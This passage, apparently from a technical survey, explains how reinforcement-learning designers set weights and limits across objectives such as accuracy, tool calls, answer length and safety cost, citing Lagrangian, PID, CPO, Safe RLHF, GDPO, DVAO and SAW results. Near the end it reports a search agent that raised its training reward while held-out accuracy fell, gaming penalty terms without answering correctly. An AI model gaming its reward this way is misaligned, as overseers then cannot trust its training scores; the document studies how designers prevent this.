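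Training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy under the current λ, then measures the average cost and updates

λ ← max( 0, λ + η ( measured cost − d ) )

where η is a step size. Suppose the limit is 4 calls per question, η is 0.01 and λ starts at 0. The first batch of runs averages 6 calls, so λ rises to 0.02. The second averages 5, and λ rises to 0.03. The third averages 3, which is below the limit, and λ falls back to 0.02. If the average stayed at 3, λ would reach zero after two more updates and calls would be free again.

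The final multiplier λ also shows how much the limit restricts the agent. *CLAUSE* (2025) describes an agent that searches a knowledge graph under separate limits on graph size, steps and tokens. At the optimum, each multiplier equals the accuracy the agent would gain if its limit rose by one unit. A multiplier of 0.02 per call means one more call would add about two percentage points to accuracy. A multiplier of zero means a higher limit would not improve accuracy.

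### When a weight gives the same policy

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that limits and weights give the same Pareto front. For each weight λ, there is a highest value of the Lagrangian L that any policy can reach. The lowest of these values is at least as high as the best reward within the limits, and the difference is the *duality gap*. The gap is zero if rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare.

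The proof uses occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each state and action. Expected reward and expected cost are both sums weighted by these frequencies. Any mixture of two policies' occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy. The agent can therefore reach every trade-off on the straight line between two policies, so the front has no inward dents that would be unreachable with a fixed weight.

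A fixed weight can still fail to produce the policy the designer wants. One example is the earlier agent that chooses its number of searches, n, in advance and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ. With a limit of 3.5 searches on average, the best policy searches three times on half the questions and four times on the rest, and succeeds 90.6% of the time. A λ just above 0.0625 gives three searches and a success rate of 87.5%, while a λ just below it gives four searches, which breaks the limit. At exactly 0.0625, three and four searches tie, so the mixture, always searching three times and always searching four times are all equally good.

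Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that monitors two regions. From its base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing at random between the two available moves does this perfectly. But if a step in either region earns less reward than a step at the base, the robot returns to base every second step and spends too little time in the regions. If a step in either region earns more, the robot stays in one region forever. If all steps earn the same, so does every policy.

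Updating the multipliers during training does not solve this, because training may stop at any of these policies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore give the policy the current multipliers as an input and keep updating them while the robot works. Whenever one region falls behind, its multiplier rises and the robot goes there. They proved that, in the long run, the robot meets its limits with probability 1 and its reward comes within a small distance of the best possible. The distance is smaller when the step size η is smaller.

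The theorem also assumes that the agent can use any policy, including random mixtures. Suppose an agent must make the same number of calls on every question. It never succeeds with zero calls, succeeds 40% of the time with two, and always succeeds with four. Under a limit of two calls, it should make two. No weight produces this choice, because four calls are best when λ is below 0.25 and zero calls are best when λ is above 0.25. Paternain and colleagues show that the loss is small for neural networks that can closely approximate every policy.

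### Why a fixed weight often misses the limit

Even if a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, tested a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of that target. When the same 20 numbers were used as step sizes for a learned multiplier, 15 came within a point. The classifier was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to it. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good weight, but each attempt would have needed another training run.

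Weights also transfer poorly between tasks. As with the penalty in TD3+BC, the right λ grows with the size of the rewards, whereas a limit stays the same. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest weight that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in a simple navigation task, 10 for two simulated robots and 30 for two others.

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, compared fixed and learned weights on simulated robots. Their method, RCPO, subtracts λ times the cost from the reward at each step and updates the weight λ more slowly than the policy. They limited average torque to 25% to protect the motors. The table gives torque and reward for RCPO and two of the four fixed weights they tried.

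| Robot | No penalty | λ = 0.1 | Learned λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

With the same fixed weight, two robots exceeded the limit and HalfCheetah earned no reward. With the learned weight, every robot stayed below the limit or no more than two points above it. But Walker met the limit without any penalty, and earned almost six times as much as it did with the learned weight. The learned weight should have stayed near zero there, so the method found a much worse policy than one it could have reached. The other two fixed weights were 0.00001 and 100, so a good fixed weight might lie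 in the large gaps between the three.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

A learned multiplier lags behind the cost because it depends on the sum of past violations. In the example with a limit of 4 calls, λ is 0.02 after the batch that averaged 6 calls and again after the batch that averaged 3. Because λ stays high after the cost has fallen, the agent makes fewer calls than it is allowed. λ then drifts down, and the cost rises above the limit again.

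Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering, where a controller that reacts only to accumulated error tends to oscillate. They borrowed the standard remedy, a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

λ = max( 0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂ )

Here Δ is the current cost minus the limit, I is the running sum of these differences (never below zero), and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. Each of the three constants K sets the strength of one term. With K_P = K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0, average costs of 6, 5 and 3 calls give multipliers of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01. The penalty now drops as soon as the agent is within the limit.

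The ordinary update made costs overshoot or oscillate in most of the robot tasks in Safety Gym, a benchmark with simulated hazards. Adding the proportional term reduced total violations in all four tasks that Stooke and colleagues studied closely, over a wide range of K_I, while returns stayed high. A very large K_I also removed the oscillations, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered returns. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further and estimates the disturbances that push the cost off target. Its experiments are also all in simulation.

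*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) does without a slowly learned multiplier. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, choose each new policy by solving a small constrained problem. The new policy must have an estimated cost within the limit and a KL divergence of at most δ from the current policy. The aim is for every policy during training to respect the limit, at least approximately. Their theorem bounds the new policy's cost by

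d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from taking one action from the new policy instead of the old one. This guarantee can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing.

CPO's experimental results are more favourable. It kept simulated robots near their limits, and *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) describes it as outperforming fixed penalties. However, Stooke and colleagues cite a Safety Gym comparison in which simple multiplier methods, which are easier to implement, did as well as CPO or better.

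### Automatic weights for divergence and entropy

The same update can set the weight β on distance from a reference policy. The designer chooses a target divergence, and β rises when the measured divergence is above the target and falls when it is below. One early variant of PPO doubled β when an update moved the policy more than 1.5 times the target and halved it when the policy moved less than two-thirds of the target. Soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for robots, uses a similar multiplier to control entropy, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, where a safety method would use one to control harm. The entropy bonus grows when the policy becomes less random than the designer wants.

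A limit on KL divergence avoids the ties that arose with the search agent, because each β gives a single best policy and the divergence changes smoothly with β. In the earlier example with three actions, limiting the divergence to 0.25 gives the same policy as β = 1, and limiting it to 2.54 gives the same policy as β = 0.25. The choice between a limit and a weight then matters mainly for tuning. A fixed weight can still work better, as in the offline experiments of Wu and colleagues, where a fixed β did slightly better than an adjusted one.

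### Limits in language-model training

*Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) brought constrained training to reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge separately which of two answers is more helpful and which is more harmful. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model, and the harmfulness judgements train a cost model. The language model is then trained to maximise average reward while keeping average cost within a limit, and a KL penalty keeps it near the reference model.

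Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) used a limit to counter overoptimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version in which the designer first trains a model without a KL penalty and notes the proxy reward at which the true score stops improving. A second run then holds the proxy reward at that level while minimising the divergence from the reference. This keeps the policy from pushing the proxy reward ever higher, but finding the right level requires a more reliable measure of quality than the proxy.

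*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to length by limiting the average number of tokens per answer. With the ordinary Lagrangian, answers shrank to almost nothing early in training because it penalises every token, even in answers well within the limit. LACONIC penalises only the tokens beyond the limit B, but still adjusts λ according to the average length of all answers. It also caps λ at B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the maximum answer length, so that a long correct answer doesn't score below a short wrong one.

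The table gives average accuracy and length on four mathematics tests for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO without a length penalty | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Fixed length penalty | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| LACONIC, B = 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |

LACONIC produced shorter and more accurate responses than the fixed penalty. Its theory explains little of this result, since it guarantees only that the loss in accuracy is at most B/L_max, or about 50 percentage points here. The limit also held only for the training problems. Responses averaged 2,462 tokens across the tests and 3,976 on AIME 2024.

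For agents, the evidence for learned weights is weaker. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 4 and 9 billion parameters on tasks whose prompts stated a budget of steps, tokens or tool calls. A single limit on average overspending would let the agent exceed tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones, so the paper's learned methods keep a separate multiplier for each budget. The table shows how far each method's success within budget fell below the best method's, averaged over eight experiments.

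| What happens when a run exceeds its budget | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Learned penalty, plus one that grows with the excess | 2.9 points |
| The reward is zero | 3.3 points |
| The reward is −1 | 6.0 points |
| Learned penalty only | 7.5 points |
| Training stops the run at the budget | 7.6 points |
| Fixed penalty that grows with the excess | 14.0 points |

The best method included a learned penalty, but giving no reward when the agent exceeded the limit did almost as well and needs no multiplier. The learned penalty on its own did much worse than this simple rule. Each method had only one training seed per setting, so the best method's 0.4-point lead means little.

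### Limiting the loss of performance instead

Sometimes designers know how well an agent must perform but not how much odd behaviour it needs. *Towards Human-Like RL* (2023) describes game-playing agents that constantly shake from side to side or spin on the spot. Some shaking helps an agent look for objects, and it is hard to say in advance how much. The paper's method, adaptive behavioural costs (ABC-RL), reverses the usual problem:

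minimise C(π) subject to R(π) ≥ v

The cost C counts changes of direction within a short window and full turns. The threshold v is based on the return an agent can achieve without the penalty. In practice, training still maximises reward minus a weighted cost, but the weight depends on the average return over the last 10 episodes. The weight stays near zero while the return is far below v and rises along an S-shaped curve as the return approaches v. The agent can therefore learn the game before it has to move naturally, which avoids the early collapse that strong penalties on tool calls can cause.

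In Banana Collector, a game about picking up yellow bananas and avoiding blue ones, ABC-RL scored slightly less than an unpenalised agent but almost never spun. An agent with a constant weight of 1 scored worst. It nearly stopped shaking but ended up spinning about as much as the unpenalised agent. All the agents outscored eight human players. A variant that follows the Lagrangian more closely also shook about as little as the human players did.

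In two of four further games, ABC-RL nearly eliminated shaking and spinning with little or no loss of score. In a third, a laser-tag game, even the unpenalised agent lost most of these habits. In the fourth, the agent has to find a hidden platform. Once the agent scored well, the penalty weight rose and discouraged the turning it needed for the search, so its score fell again. ABC-RL still did better there than the constant weight, but worse than the unpenalised agent. Each result comes from three runs.

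*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) applies the reversed problem to language models. The method minimises the length budget for each question while keeping expected reward above a threshold, so the designer does not have to guess how many tokens a question needs.

### What a limit does not settle

If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier λ grows forever. For example, if the task takes at least 2 calls and the limit is 1, the earlier step size raises λ by at least 0.01 per update. After 1,000 updates λ is at least 10, and the agent has almost no incentive to do the task. Ramirez and colleagues point out that this endless growth is a useful warning. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) uses this warning in a planner for self-driving cars, which learns a multiplier for each state and treats a state as unsafe if its multiplier passes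 a set threshold. Capping λ prevents the endless growth, but training may then settle on a policy that breaks the limit.

Limits on averages also permit rare, large violations. An agent that makes 3 calls on each of 99 questions and 103 on the next averages 4 calls per question. This may be acceptable when the limit is on computation, but a language model with low average harm can still occasionally give a very dangerous answer. *Leash* (2025) starts from a limit on every answer's length and relaxes it to a limit on the average because the strict version is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning.

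Researchers have strengthened the safety limit in several ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the trained model to meet its limit with high probability, because *Safe RLHF* does not ensure this. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions a method that constrains the whole distribution of harm, which addresses rare cases more directly. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training to meet the limits, including those used only to gather feedback. All of these methods still depend on a cost that measures harm correctly.

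Someone also has to choose the limit d, which is easier when the number comes from outside, such as a memory budget or a legal maximum. Later changes to a limit are also easy to see. Raising it from 4 calls to 6 openly relaxes the requirement, whereas Ramirez and colleagues warn that lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning. But if a fifth call is only slightly worse than a fourth, any cut-off is arbitrary, and a weight based on the price of a call describes the problem better.

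## How are the weights of several objectives chosen together?

An agent may have to be accurate, make few tool calls, reason briefly and stay near a reference policy. The designer must then set several weights that interact. For example, a designer might set a penalty of 0.02 for each tool call and 0.00004 for each token. If a call usually adds 500 tokens, its total penalty is usually 0.04, twice what the designer intended.

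Penalties that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and answers 70% of questions correctly when it works through them and 20% when it guesses immediately. Working through a question incurs three penalties of 0.2 each, and guessing incurs none. With only one of the penalties, the average reward is 0.50 for working and 0.20 for guessing. With all three, the average reward for working falls to 0.10, so the best policy is to guess.

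### Dominance and the Pareto front

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. An agent that answers 80% of questions with five calls dominates one that answers 75% with six, but not one that answers 70% with three, which makes fewer calls. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*, and the designer only needs to choose among these.

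The usual way to combine objectives is *linear scalarisation*, which multiplies each objective's score by a weight and adds the results, as in task reward minus λ times a penalty. The method works well when every objective has a price. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mine that produces several minerals, where the weights are the day's prices per kilo.

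However, some policies on the Pareto front never have the highest weighted sum. Consider three policies with these scores:

| Policy | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Sum with weights w and 1 − w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3w |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 − 3w |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

None of A, B and C dominates another. A has the highest sum when w is above 0.5, and B when w is below 0.5. The higher of these two sums is always at least 1.5, so C never has the highest sum. The *convex hull* of the points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. On a graph of the two scores, a weighted sum can only select points on the hull's upper-right edge. Here that edge is the straight line from A to B, and C lies below it. A mine owner might still prefer C because it provides some of each mineral to clients who want different ones. The earlier agent that had to make zero, two or four calls on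 every question had the same problem, since no weight made it choose two.

Mixing policies can remove the problem. Tossing a coin to choose A or B scores an average of 1.5 on each objective, which dominates C. An agent that acts repeatedly can also alternate between A and B, which dominates C if the discount is above 0.5. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* explains that, if mixing is acceptable, mixing the policies that are optimal for some set of weights can produce every trade-off on the Pareto front. But as in the earlier search example, a weight cannot determine the proportions of the mixture, so the designer has to set them separately or use a limit.

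Mixing is not always acceptable. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. Suppose A, B and C are treatments, and a patient's benefit is the lower of the two scores their treatment gives them. C gives every patient a benefit of 1. The coin toss gives each patient scores of either 3 and 0 or 0 and 3, so every patient's benefit is 0, even though the average scores are higher than C's. A designer therefore has to decide whether to judge by the average scores or by the outcome of each run.

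### Why equal weights do not give equal influence

A reward affects training only through its differences between attempts. Let σₖ be the standard deviation of reward k within a group of attempts, and Aₖ the advantage that GRPO would calculate from that reward alone. The advantage for a weighted sum of two rewards is then

A = (w₁σ₁A₁ + w₂σ₂A₂) / σ_sum

where σ_sum is the standard deviation of the weighted sum. The influence of each reward is its weight times its standard deviation. If correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a length term has one of 0.05, equal weights give length a tenth of the influence of correctness. But if every attempt in the group is correct, σ₁ is zero and the advantage is simply A₂, so length has all the influence, as in the earlier examples. As the model improves and more groups become fully correct, the balance shifts towards length even though the designer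 has changed nothing.

The division also changes the strength of a KL penalty in the loss, because GRPO rescales the rewards but not the penalty. In the units of the original reward, a penalty weight of β acts like βσ_sum. With β = 0.04, that is 0.02 in a group whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.0002 in a group where it is 0.005. The pull toward the reference policy is therefore weakest in groups whose rewards differ only by a small penalty.

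### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, calculate an advantage for each reward and combine them afterwards:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂

One aim of GDPO is to keep distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two attempts and two pass-or-fail rewards, and the worse attempt earns neither reward. GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better attempt earns one reward or both. GDPO's advantages are twice as large when the better attempt earns both, before GDPO rescales them across the whole batch.

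GDPO does not keep every distinction between attempts. Liu and colleagues give the example of three attempts that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. GRPO learns nothing from these attempts because their totals are equal. They say GDPO would learn from them, but with equal weights its two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel out.

Under GDPO, a weight sets a reward's share of the influence, whatever units the reward is in. In the earlier example, length had a tenth as much influence as correctness, and under GDPO it has the same amount. A designer who switches to GDPO and keeps the old weights may therefore make the length penalty much stronger. When every attempt is correct, length is still the only reward with any influence.

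Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. They tried giving a length reward for every short answer and giving it only for short answers that were correct. The table shows results on AIME 2024.

| Length reward | Method | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
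| Any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Short and correct answers only | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Short and correct answers only | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Giving the length reward only to correct answers improved accuracy about as much as switching from GRPO to GDPO did, but more answers then exceeded the length limit.

The restriction also made the weights work as expected, so that lowering the weight of the length reward steadily increased the share of overlong answers. Without it, when any short answer earned the reward, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Keeping answers short was so much easier than solving the problems that, at equal weights, the model learned it almost completely within 100 steps while its accuracy fell.

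Evidence from other teams is mixed. Verma tried four versions of separate normalisation on a search agent, and none beat the best earlier version, which combined the rewards into one, scaled the other terms by how correct the answer was, and controlled entropy separately. Verma attributes this to correlated rewards, since attempts that search well also tend to use their evidence better and cost more. The evidence is weak because one version crashed and another ran out of memory. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) nevertheless uses GDPO to train a search agent.

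### Weights that change during training

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, also normalise each reward separately, but replace each weight with

wₖσₖ / Σₗ wₗσₗ

This gives more weight to rewards that vary more within the group. For two rewards, the combined advantage is

A = (w₁σ₁A₁ + w₂σ₂A₂) / (w₁σ₁ + w₂σ₂)

DVAO's numerator is the same as for an ordinary weighted sum under GRPO, so it leaves the balance between the rewards in each group unchanged, even when every attempt is correct and length has all the influence. Its divisor is never smaller than GRPO's divisor, σ_sum, and can be much larger when the rewards conflict. If two rewards have equal influence and a correlation of −0.8, DVAO's advantages are about a third as large as GRPO's. If one reward has ten times the influence of the other, DVAO's advantages are at most 18% smaller, whatever the correlation.

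The table lists accuracy, then the share of answers that met the length limit (for mathematics) or the required format (for tool use). Every method with two rewards began with equal weights.

| Method | Mathematics, 4 billion parameters | Mathematics, 8 billion | Tool use, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8%, 90.4% | 33.3%, 94.3% | 36.1%, 5.7% |
| Accuracy reward only | 39.9%, 77.8% | 52.6%, 63.5% | 36.6%, 5.6% |
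| Weighted sum of rewards | 39.0%, 96.4% | 46.3%, 98.7% | 51.0%, 60.5% |
| Separate normalisation | 38.8%, 96.2% | 45.4%, 98.8% | 53.5%, 64.7% |
| GDPO | 13.4%, 97.8% | 14.7%, 100.0% | 52.7%, 65.9% |
| DVAO | 42.2%, 99.9% | 47.5%, 99.9% | 56.7%, 76.7% |

DVAO had the best accuracy of the methods with two rewards. Length control still reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by five points compared with training on accuracy alone.

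In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, GDPO left both mathematics models less accurate than before training, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. Separate normalisation without the batch rescaling did not cause this failure, so the likely cause is the rescaling or the way Jiang and colleagues implemented it. Liu and colleagues, however, found that training sometimes failed without the rescaling. The two teams' models also differed before training. Most answers to hard problems from Liu and colleagues' models were too long, whereas about 90% of the answers from Jiang and colleagues' models already met the length limit.

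Jiang and colleagues also varied the accuracy weight from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2, with the two weights adding up to 1, for mathematics with the 4-billion-parameter model and tool use with the 3-billion-parameter one. DVAO gave the best trade-offs on both tasks and kept compliance with the length limit or format high throughout. The weighted sum of rewards soon levelled off, separate normalisation was unstable, and GDPO's results fluctuated without a clear pattern. With these three methods, changing a weight did not reliably move the model along the front.

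Jiang and colleagues attribute DVAO's lead to how it balances the rewards. The algebra suggests that at least its lead over the weighted sum is instead due to smaller updates from groups in which the objectives conflict. Some of the lead may also be chance, since the main results come from one trained model per method.

Models learn some objectives sooner than others, and once a model has learned an objective, the remaining differences in that objective's reward may be mostly noise. To address this, *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) calculates each reward's *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean, across the whole batch. Each reward's weight is its coefficient divided by the sum of the coefficients for all rewards.

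The next table illustrates their reasoning with four attempts. The model has nearly mastered the first skill, and only attempt 1 shows any sign of the second. The GDPO column omits the batch rescaling, and the SAW column treats these four attempts as the whole batch.

| Attempt | Mastered skill | New skill | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.00 | +0.32 | +1.73 |
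| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | +1.63 | +0.84 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

GRPO and GDPO reinforce attempt 2 most because of a small difference in a skill the model already has. SAW gives the new skill 99% of the weight, so training reinforces attempt 1.

A reward with little variation may still matter a lot. Suppose a safety reward is 1 in 99% of attempts and 0 in the rest, while half the attempts are correct. The coefficients of variation are 0.10 and 1, so SAW gives safety only 9% of the weight, even if each failure is serious. The designer can correct this by multiplying SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but someone then has to choose them. The coefficient also depends on where a reward's zero lies, so a very low minimum score can make the reward seem to vary less than it does.

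The measured gains are small. SAW raised accuracy on a tool-calling test by 0.08 to 1.04 percentage points, depending on the model and whether it was combined with GRPO or GDPO. He and colleagues averaged these scores over four evaluations, which does not show how much results would vary between training runs. With GRPO, SAW raised the score for summaries from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20, but the same language-model judge supplied both the training reward and the final score. SAW adds less than 3% to training time, compared with 159% to 189% for a method that derives weights from each objective's gradient. He and colleagues tested only two rewards at a time.

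### A separate KL limit for each objective

*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) replaces the weights with limits on how far each objective may move the policy. For each objective k, the method finds an improved policy qₖ that scores as highly as possible on that objective while satisfying

KL(qₖ ‖ π_old) < εₖ

where π_old is the current policy. It then fits a single new policy to all the improved ones. A larger limit εₖ gives objective k more say in the update.

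These limits do not depend on the units of the rewards. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a divergence limit of 0.25 gave the same policy as a penalty weight of β = 1. If the rewards were 0, 10 and 20, the same limit would give the same policy, but the matching β would be 10.

The limits can still amplify noise. Even if all actions are almost equally good for objective k, the method can use nearly the whole limit εₖ to favour the ones that look slightly better. The designer may therefore need to lower εₖ once the agent has mastered that objective.

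### Leaving the choice until later

A designer may not know the right trade-off during training, or different users may want different ones. One solution is to give the policy the weights as an input and train it on many different weightings. The user then chooses the weights when running the agent. The effort settings described earlier do this for a single trade-off. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) aims to cover the whole Pareto front with one network.

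Another solution is to train a model for each objective and combine them afterwards. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows why this can work. If πₖ is the best policy for reward k alone, and the weights add up to 1, the best policy for the weighted sum is proportional to

π₁^w₁ × π₂^w₂ × …

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and one model chooses the first with probability 0.8 while another chooses it with probability 0.1. With equal weights, the combined policy chooses it with probability 0.4. This calculation is exact for probabilities of whole answers if all the models share the same reference and β, but only approximate when a trainer combines the models token by token. A related method, Rewarded Soups, instead averages the parameters of the trained networks, which does not follow from the formula.

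Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, avoid training altogether. They run one model with a separate prompt for each preference, such as "use concise language", and multiply the resulting token probabilities in this way. While the model writes, they also shift weight towards neglected preferences:

wₖ ∝ (initial wₖ) × exp( −Rₖ / τ )

Rₖ estimates how well the answer so far meets preference k, and τ sets how closely the weights stay to the user's initial choice. If two preferences start with equal weights and score 2 and 1, their weights become 0.27 and 0.73 at τ = 1. A language model judged that 75% of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers met all four of a user's preferences, compared with 70% when the prompt simply listed the preferences.

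Some objectives should take strict priority over others. A *lexicographic* ordering compares policies on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. Exact ties are rare, so in practice the second objective may never matter. The agent that chooses its number of searches in advance always gains a little from another search, so if success has strict priority, it will use all 15. A threshold avoids this. If any success rate above 95% is good enough, the agent can stop at five searches, where it succeeds 96.9% of the time. Liu and colleagues' restricted length reward applies a threshold to each answer by counting brevity only if the answer is correct.

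### How designers choose in practice

Hayes and colleagues describe the usual way of choosing weights as "a semi-blind manual process". An engineer assigns rewards and penalties, trains an agent, looks at its behaviour and adjusts the numbers until the result seems acceptable. This tests only a few of the possible trade-offs, so the accepted policy may be far from the best one. For example, one study of clutch control got acceptable results with a single combined reward, but a second study compared several ways of combining speed and smoothness and found better policies.

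Trial and error also leaves important decisions to the engineer. For a reservoir, the weights determine how much flood risk is acceptable in return for irrigation, and the people affected should decide this. Asking them to choose weights is a poor method, because doubling the weight on power generation does not double the power. Hayes and colleagues recommend first finding out what the users value and whether they accept random policies. The designer can then work out which policies could be best and let the users choose among them by comparing their actual results.

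Verma describes how a combined reward can fail, using the example of a search agent. The reward added a score for correctness to a score for using the retrieved evidence, then subtracted penalties for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed actions. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while average accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. At step 1,302, training collapsed as answers grew too long. Verma doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

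Verma concluded that different weights would not fix this, because the agent could improve the other four terms without answering correctly. The new reward was

R = F + F s(F) B

where F is the correctness score from 0 to 1, B is the weighted total of the other terms, and s(F) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). The multiplier F s(F) is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a correct one. Verma reports that this stopped the reward hacking. It also removes the penalties from completely wrong answers, so a failed attempt earns the same after 15 searches as after one. Verma has not finished the experiments that remove one term at a time, so it is unclear whether the agent needs all five.

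### A procedure for setting the weights

Before training, the designer can run the starting policy on a few hundred tasks and record the average and the within-group standard deviation of each term. The averages show the total penalty for a typical run, which counts an action more than once if several terms penalise it. The standard deviations show which terms will dominate the updates. Both change as the model learns, so the designer needs to check them again during training.

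The designer can easily use the same records to test for a do-nothing policy. This involves comparing the total reward for the intended behaviour with the totals for giving up at once, guessing without any calls and using the whole budget. If guessing earns more, as in the example with three penalties of 0.2, the weights need to change. Even if the weights pass this test, strong penalties can still cause a collapse early in training.

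The next step is to sweep the weights, starting with values far apart, since small changes may do nothing. The next weight to try is the one at which two policies already found earn the same total reward. In the earlier search example, λ = 0.01 leads to six searches and λ = 0.6 to none, and these two policies tie at λ = 0.984/6, or 0.164. Training at that weight gives a new policy, with two searches. If it had given nothing better than the first two, no weight between 0.01 and 0.6 could have produced a better policy either. This assumes that training finds the exact optimum, so real runs need some repetition. Testing every combination of five values for each of three weights would take 125 runs, so most designers will have to vary one weight at a time and then recheck the others.

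The designer should compare the resulting policies on measures that are not part of the reward, using enough questions to tell the policies apart. When accuracy is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 36 questions and 4.4 with 500. On one question set, Verma's agent scored 66.7% in a small test and 55.6% in a larger one. Choosing the policy with the best of many noisy scores also overestimates how good that policy is, so its final score should come from questions that were not used to choose it.

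During training, each term needs its own graph, because the total can rise while an important term falls. It is hard to predict which term will improve first. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, length improved first and correctness suffered. In He and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, the format score rose quickly only after correctness had levelled off at 25 to 30 steps. Graphs of behaviour can give an earlier warning than graphs of reward. In Verma's failed runs with separate normalisation, the number of turns per question jumped about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests saving a checkpoint and intervening when turns exceed 1.5 times their usual number. This threshold comes from a single project and will need adjusting elsewhere.
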